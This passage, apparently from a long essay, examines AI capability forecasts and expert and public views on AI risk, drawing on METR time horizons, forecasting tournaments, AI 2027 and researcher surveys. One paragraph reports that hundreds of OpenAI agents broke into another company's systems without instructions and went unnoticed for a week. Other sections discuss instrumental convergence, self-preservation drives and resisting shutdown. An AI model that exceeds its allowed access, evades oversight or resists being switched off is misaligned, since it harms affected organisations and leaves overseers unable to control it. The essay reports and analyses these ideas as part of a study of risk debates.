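Even so, a horizon of seven hours would be almost five times what the straight line predicted. The overall rate of growth is also more certain than any single horizon. In a pseudonymous re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check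 whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, much of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was over the easier range, and the rise from 1 hour to 12 hours in the following year was more impressive.

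### What a forecasting tournament found

One researcher's surprise is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence. Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of their answers could be scored, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

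| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

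Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the table has only four results, and all of them depended on the rapid improvement of large language models. Someone who misjudged that would probably have got all four wrong, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

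The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so a general tendency to underestimate growth can't explain both sets of errors. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

On average, individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The questions favoured these formulas because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

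The Institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose views on long-range risks deserved more trust, but the correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range views were all close to zero. The superforecasters' accuracy on other questions is therefore not proof that their low estimates of AI risk are right. The olympiad result doesn't prove those estimates wrong either, because the superforecasters' mistake there was about what AI could do. The disagreement about risk continued after the tournament, and in 2023 the Institute brought concerned and skeptical forecasters together in an adversarial collaboration to look for its causes.

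### How forecasts changed by 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

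AI soon outpaced the panel's forecasts on narrower questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The advance was smaller than the percentages suggest because, as a reader of the post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

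The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. It was 1.5 hours when the 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the experts' answers. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months. Even if the horizon then grew by only 1.9 hours every eight months, it would pass eight hours in 2028. The experts' date is later than that, so they apparently expected something to slow AI down. This inference is uncertain because the medians for the two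 questions may come from different people.

A similar expectation may lie behind the panel's longer-range forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came. To qualify, an AI would have to outperform a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

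### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters have overestimated how fast AI would improve. In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, that such a detailed story was never likely to come true in every detail. But its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

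In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the things they could measure (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). If that pace continued, a development that the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. AI Futures Project acknowledges that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, and says it did not yet know of a METR study in which AI tools had slowed developers down.

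Lifland and Kokotajlo may have been generous in grading their own forecast, but they still reported that it was about 50% too fast. They could measure the error only because they had attached numbers and dates to their claims, as Simon had in 1957. Their error was also much smaller than his.

Others overestimated AI progress by more. Elon Musk predicted that in 2025 AI would probably be smarter than any single human. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of that year, and it did not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people also expected somewhat more progress than occurred. Forecasters in 2022 had underestimated progress, so forecasts can't be corrected by always adjusting them in the same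 direction.

By November 2026 people disagreed about whether events had overtaken the *AI 2027* scenario. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the result put events several months ahead of the scenario.

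The technology writer Ramez Naam drew the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Both findings could be correct, because METR looked at how fast models improve on tasks with clear answers, while Naam looked at how much messy everyday work they can do.

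### When trends bend

No real quantity grows exponentially forever, and a person who expects AI progress to slow down is not making a mistake in arithmetic. The difficulty is that the early part of a curve reveals very little about when it will bend. Epidemiologists have a simple model of this:

new cases per day = r × Cᵖ

In one model of an epidemic, the number of new cases per day is rC^p, where C is the number of cases so far. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. *Is it growing exponentially fast* compares this with growth when p is 0.96, with r at 0.4 and one starting case. After five days, both values of p give about 7 cases. After 15 days, there are about 220 cases when p is 0.96 and 400 when growth is exponential, and after 25 days there are 4,500 and 22,000. If p were 0.96, an exponential curve fitted to the first week would match the data very well but give a forecast for day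 25 that was nearly five times too high.

In early 2020, German experts warned that COVID-19 infections would grow exponentially and that people fail to understand such growth. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* reports that a straight line fitted the daily number of people falling ill before the lockdown much better than an exponential curve did. People may already have been avoiding each other because of the warnings, which would make this another case of Merton's self-defeating prediction.

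METR fits an exponential trend because it has seen no sign of slowing. It has also considered an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, but notes that with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the measurements produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

A forecaster therefore needs a reason from outside the curve to expect it to bend at a particular time. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, will become harder to expand. AI companies have recently made fast progress with this training. While it takes up 1% of a company's computing, the company can do ten times as much of it by increasing its total computing by only 9%. Once it takes up half, doing ten times as much would require more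 than five times the total computing. METR's study of Anthropic gives a reason to doubt a slowdown, since AI that speeds up AI research could keep the curve rising or make it steeper. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Small differences in such assumptions can change a forecast by decades. In a note published by METR (2026), a main contributor to the time-horizon research discusses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One of the model's settings controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. There is little data on what the value should be, so two people who accept all of METR's measurements can still choose different values, and that choice can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

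### From capability to consequences

Even if they agreed on the curve as well, they would still have to decide what an AI with a given time horizon would do to the world, and they can infer less about this from the horizon than its name suggests. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at only half of all 12-hour tasks, and the METR author points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, whereas most jobs involve other people, knowledge that nobody has written down, and results that are a matter of opinion.

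Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. The same author estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of nearly two hours for programming, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

METR has begun to test AI models on work that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results on longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions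 of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check a new research direction that way.

People who expect the same test scores from AI still disagree about how much weight to give the gap between those scores and real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. A person can expect high scores soon and still think that AI that can do all human work is decades away, because they consider the scores a poor guide to whether AI can do that work.

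A capability forecast also leaves out what the AI will choose to do and what people will let it do. OpenAI could have inferred from a high enough score on hacking tasks in early 2026 that its agents were able to break into another company's systems. It could not have predicted from that score that hundreds of them would do so in July without instructions, or that nobody at OpenAI would realise for a week.

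## Technical expertise and knowledge of the risk arguments

The engineers who missed the attack knew those agents better than anyone outside OpenAI did. Expertise did not settle the dispute over leaded petrol either, since Hamilton and Kehoe had both studied lead's effects on the body. In AI, expertise can mean knowing how to build the systems or knowing the arguments about how they might escape human control, and many people know far more about one than the other.

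### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers worked out the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he proposed a curve for how trust in a technology varies with people's closeness to it. He called the intuitive view, that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it, an oversimplification.

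If people's uncertainty is plotted against their distance from the making of the knowledge, the line starts high, falls into a trough and climbs again. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures for missiles had many doubts, because they knew what the tests left out. For instance, they had tested the missiles over the ocean, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic. Officers and officials who relied on the figures without producing them were the most certain. Doubt rose again among people further away, especially those who favoured a rival weapon such as the bomber. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue.

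If AI follows the same curve, researchers should be less sure of it than the executives, investors and ministers who act on their results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think it does. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed AI researchers from University College London and concluded that "distance lends enchantment". Their survey is weak evidence for this. It shows that researchers have many different worries, but people can each be quite certain and still worry about different things. The survey also left out executives and investors, who should be the most certain if the curve applies.

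The people closest to the newest systems work at a handful of companies, and some of them readily predict major consequences from AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

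The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

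These insiders expect AI to become very powerful and doubt that anyone can reliably control it. MacKenzie's curve describes confidence in a technology, which an engineer can lack because the technology may not work or because it may work too well. Someone with a high P(doom) and someone who thinks AI is mostly hype could therefore both fall at the uncertain end of the curve, so it can't explain why some builders warn about AI while others dismiss the risk. Researchers who study climate modellers have also questioned whether the people who make a model are always the best judges of it.

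The simple picture that MacKenzie rejected seems to fit university researchers better. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey by Philipp Brauner and colleagues of 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands, and 1,110 members of the German public. Each person rated some of 71 scenarios for what AI might do within ten years. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. They considered the apocalyptic scenarios highly unlikely. In judging a scenario overall, the experts gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave risks much more weight.

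The answers date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the respondents' views may have changed since. It is also unclear how much the experts' training helped them judge the scenarios. It would help them judge whether software can make a medical diagnosis, but computer scientists have no special knowledge of whether AI will make people lonelier, which was another scenario.

### Tools and agents

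In his 2025 survey, Field looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short text.

Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that others overstate the danger of catastrophe. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

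The table gives average agreement with five of the statements before the reading, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
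| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The averages for safety researchers are rough, because the survey included at most about ten of them. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also supported the survey. Still, they differed from the others about capability as well as danger, since only they leaned towards thinking that existing methods can produce AGI. The groups were much closer on self-preservation.

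Field also asked people how well they knew certain concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same few subgoals whatever their main goals are. A very capable machine built to make trains run on time would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't do its job while off. It would also have a reason to acquire money and computing power, which would help with almost any task. A machine built to discover drugs would have the same reasons, and neither would need a survival instinct. Samuel might have called these subgoals subsidiary intentions.

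People can understand this argument and still reject it. A machine with a modest task may gain little from extra resources, and it might not pursue its goal so single-mindedly. One of Field's participants wrote that current language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

Most participants did not know the concept of instrumental convergence, at least by name. In Field's table, 63% of participants and 70% of academics had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and about 16% of participants knew a little about it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it.

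The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Field also asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

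### Do the arguments change people's minds?

Field's result may also arise because people who are already worried about AI read about the danger. Catholics who can define transubstantiation probably attend Mass more often than those who can't, but few of them started attending because of the definition. Safety researchers had chosen to work on the problem, and many of the terms in the survey came from their field.

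A few safety researchers could account for much of the pattern. About 25 of the 111 participants knew scalable oversight well, and about four of those agreed that we can always turn an AI off. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers and none of them agreed, then four of the other 15 did, or 27%. That is a good deal closer to 41%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance in such a small group. For instrumental convergence, the correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

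People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of participants were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, so some who didn't know the term must have accepted the idea's best-known conclusion.

In a more direct test, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings: an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary *Wired* article about the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants liked Russell's essay best. They were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

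This doesn't show that arguments have no effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change. The reading took less than five minutes, and some participants may have known the arguments already.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes presenting the case that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people answered an anonymous poll by choosing one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and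 After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, 60% moved to a higher range and nobody moved to a lower one. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, only 22% moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are very little evidence, since there would be a one-in-four chance of both moving down if each were equally likely to move either way.

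The audience was small and had chosen to come. Even before the talk, its median estimate was in the 40–60% range. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which may have raised their answers. They gave their second answer minutes after hearing a persuasive speaker, who is also a co-author of the study. No comparison group heard a talk by a skeptic, which might have moved newcomers just as readily the other way.

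The answers from before the talk are a better test of whether knowledge raises concern. People who already knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than newcomers did. Their estimates should have been higher if learning the arguments reliably made people worry. But this test is also flawed, because newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to attend a talk with that title.

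So the arguments can raise concern among people who have just heard them, though neither study followed anyone for longer than an evening. Unfamiliarity with the arguments also can't explain the views of the best-known skeptics. Samuel wrote his rebuttal after reading Wiener's article, and LeCun has argued about AI risk with Bengio and Hinton for years.

### What researchers say worries them most

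Most surveys of AI researchers ask for forecasts, but O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and kept 4,260 responses for analysis. Of these, 3,718 included an answer to the open question, and 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%) were all more common.

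The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Some answers fell into more than one category, so combining all of these with existential risk would give at most 12%, and most researchers would still have named something else. The combined group would be slightly ahead of malicious use, although malicious use and misuse together could make up as much as 20%.

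Researchers' biggest worries also varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable, as about half (51%) did. Of those who did, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry most about hype (10%, compared with 2%).

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It shows that few researchers think of extinction first when asked what worries them, but the rest may still consider it possible.

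### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

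AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled from 5% to 10%. Opinion may have changed less than this suggests, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift can double the median. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

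The surveys by AI Impacts and University College London took place within six months of each other, and both drew on people who publish AI research. Here are their results next to Field's:

| Survey | What researchers answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | What one thing worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% said they do |
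| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | The probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% said 10% or more |
| Field | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field | Whether people overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agreed |

A single researcher could hold all of these views without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks AI will almost certainly flood the internet with false information and has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She names misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day. She expects AI to do more good than harm, but she agrees that her colleagues should be concerned. She also thinks that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% overstate the danger. Newspapers could count her both among the 97% who don't put extinction first and among the half who see a serious chance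 of it.

Several researchers object to how AI Impacts asks its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that for some of them respondents had to assume that someone will build machines able to outperform humans at every task. A risk estimate made on that assumption leaves out the chance that nobody ever builds such machines, so it can be higher than the respondent's P(doom).

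Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face criticised AI Impacts for not inviting researchers from two leading conferences on AI and ethics. Others distrust the survey because some of its funding comes from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival.

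Grace replied that at least one survey of researchers should include questions about this risk, without replacing questions about other harms. She did ask about other harms in her survey, and Grace and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents thought six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. She has also written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The funding is a reason to check the questions carefully, but it doesn't show that people answered them insincerely.

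Both surveys may be unrepresentative. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, as did 7.6% of those University College London invited. People with strong views, whether alarmed or enthusiastic, may be more likely to answer. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal AI Impacts used to compile its list.

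Survey answers can depend on wording even when two questions seem to be about the same thing. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date is 56 years later, and the people who ran the survey aren't sure either. Such different answers to similar questions should make readers cautious about treating a median of 10% as a measurement.

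Experts' estimates also depend on how severe a harm they are asked about. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts through a Delphi study, in which people give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. More than $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to those of the other surveys.

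## Research routines, incentives and professional identity

AI researchers were asked in the surveys what they think about harm. In ordinary scientific work, nobody asks researchers about it, and many don't consider it on their own.

### People who never ask

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI. Eighteen had seen their own research have unintended effects. All 20 said researchers should think about such effects throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

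Most of the researchers thought about consequences only when a form required it or after something had gone wrong. One put a demonstration of a language system online, expecting few people to try it, but the public sent it more than a million inputs that caused it to make mistakes. Another changed research topics after reading strangers' comments on Reddit.

Many interviewees also assumed that somebody else was checking for risks. Doctoral students relied on their advisers to spot dangerous ideas, while several professors thought students were well prepared because they now take ethics courses. Others trusted their university's ethics board, but in the United States these boards protect the people who take part in a study, and federal rules bar them from considering the study's effects on society. Some interviewees felt that good intentions were enough protection, or that nobody would bother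 to misuse an obscure prototype.

The interviewees had no method for anticipating consequences. Computer scientists learn how to test whether a program is fast, but few learn how to work out what people will do with it. Universities also reward quick progress and publications, and time spent thinking about consequences adds to neither. The interviewers picked the 20 people for variety, so the exact numbers mean little. The interviewees also knew what the interview was about, so their unanimous view that the subject is important is weaker evidence than their admission that they neglect it.

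Published papers show the same neglect. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and another leading conference, ICML, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible harm, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. This is partly because many of the researchers were not writing about society, since 68 of the papers named no social need that the work might serve. But 32 did name one, and only two mentioned a harm. Conference papers are short, so some researchers may have thought about harms but left them out.

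Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to search for new medicines. Its researchers first considered how people could misuse such software when the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited the company to speak about it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the paper that followed, in which the researchers admit that "the thought had never previously struck us", although they had worked with computers and AI for decades. When they looked into it, they found that the danger was real. They explained that people in drug discovery have no training in misuse and that nobody requires them to consider it.

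Merton would probably have attributed the researchers' lack of foresight to the "imperious immediacy of interest" rather than ignorance, because they had the knowledge they needed but were busy with something else. Silence is therefore hard to interpret, since a scientist who has never warned about AI may have judged the danger to be small or may have no opinion on it.

### Impact statements and other prompts

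In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering harms as well as benefits. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites an analysis by Nanayakkara and colleagues, who found that such statements often left out negative consequences or were abstract and vague. NeurIPS has since replaced the statement with a checklist that gives researchers more guidance.

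The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed called impact statements "superficial". One pointed out that researchers think about consequences when they write the statement, after the study is finished, rather than when they design it. Another said that reviewers hardly consider the statement when deciding whether to accept a paper. Grant applicants, who have money at stake, tend to describe only good effects. There is little sign that requiring people to write about consequences made them better at anticipating them.

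Designers have also produced aids for thinking ahead, such as packs of cards with questions about who might use or suffer from a product, but people have often assumed without testing that these aids work. Two members of the interview team, Rock Yuren Pang and Katharina Reinecke, later helped to build and test BLIP, a tool that collects articles about technologies that had bad effects and uses a language model to summarise and sort them. In trials published in 2024, 15 computer scientists listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or by searching the web. Nobody yet knows how many of the listed harms will occur, so the longer lists could contain more correct warnings, more false alarms or both.

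Voluntary reporting of risks was still poor in 2025. Pooja Rao and colleagues examined model cards, the short documents in which developers describe an AI model, and found that only 14% mentioned any risks. In nearly all of those, developers had copied the passage about risks from a small number of other cards.

### Motivated reasoning

People who do consider a harm may still prefer one answer to another. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explained how a preference can affect a conclusion without the person noticing:

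1. Someone wants a particular conclusion to be true.
2. They also want to be rational, so they look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer.
3. They search their memory for facts and rules of evidence that support the conclusion, and sometimes combine these into new arguments. Because of what they want, they recall only part of what they know.
4. They don't realise that the search was one-sided, or that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite.
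5. If the justification seems good enough, they accept the conclusion. If they can't find one, they usually accept the unwelcome answer.

An engineer who hopes that her AI system is safe may remember warnings that proved exaggerated, such as Ehrlich's predictions of famine and the fears about recombinant DNA, while a campaigner who gave up a career to warn about AI may remember warnings that proved right, such as those about leaded petrol and CFCs. All of these cases are real, and each person probably knows the other's examples too.

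In one of her experiments, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Caffeine consumption made no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the risk as minor. Heavy consumers of both sexes had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, so the women probably doubted the article because the serious risk it described applied to them.

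In a later experiment, with B. R. Sherman, people read a detailed description of a study linking caffeine to a serious disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated its parts less sound, though they still recognised which parts were stronger. Knowledge and careful reading therefore don't remove the bias, and may even help people find better objections.

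People are less biased when they expect to have to justify a judgement to others. They consider more possibilities and rely less on first impressions. But Kunda reports that this works only if they are told before they see the evidence, and not if they are told just before they give their judgement. This may help explain the poor results at NeurIPS, where researchers had to account for the consequences of projects they had already completed.

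It is hard to prove that any particular person is reasoning this way. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, explain that what people want to be true is usually also what they already believe. An AI developer who criticises a paper about AI takeover may be protecting his work. Or his years of experience may give him sound reasons to think the paper is wrong, in which case it is sensible for him to look harder for mistakes. He would criticise the paper in either case. In one experiment they describe, researchers tried to separate the effects of beliefs and wishes by asking people about both before they judged a study, and by hiding the study's results from some of them. Beliefs and wishes each affected the judgements.

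Hutmacher and colleagues also think a threat to a person's identity may matter more than one to their comfort or income. A coffee drinker who rejects bad news about coffee may be defending a pleasure, or his image of himself as someone who enjoys coffee. If they are right, a professor with no shares in any AI company could still resist the idea that her life's work is dangerous, and so could a safety researcher resist the idea that there is little to worry about if his friends and reputation all come from the field.

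### Toxicologists and their employers

Surveys of toxicologists give some idea of how much experts' judgements vary with their employer. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology*. Toxicologists in industry thought chemicals less harmful than those at universities or in government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, repeated the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada. The table shows how many agreed with two statements about animal tests.

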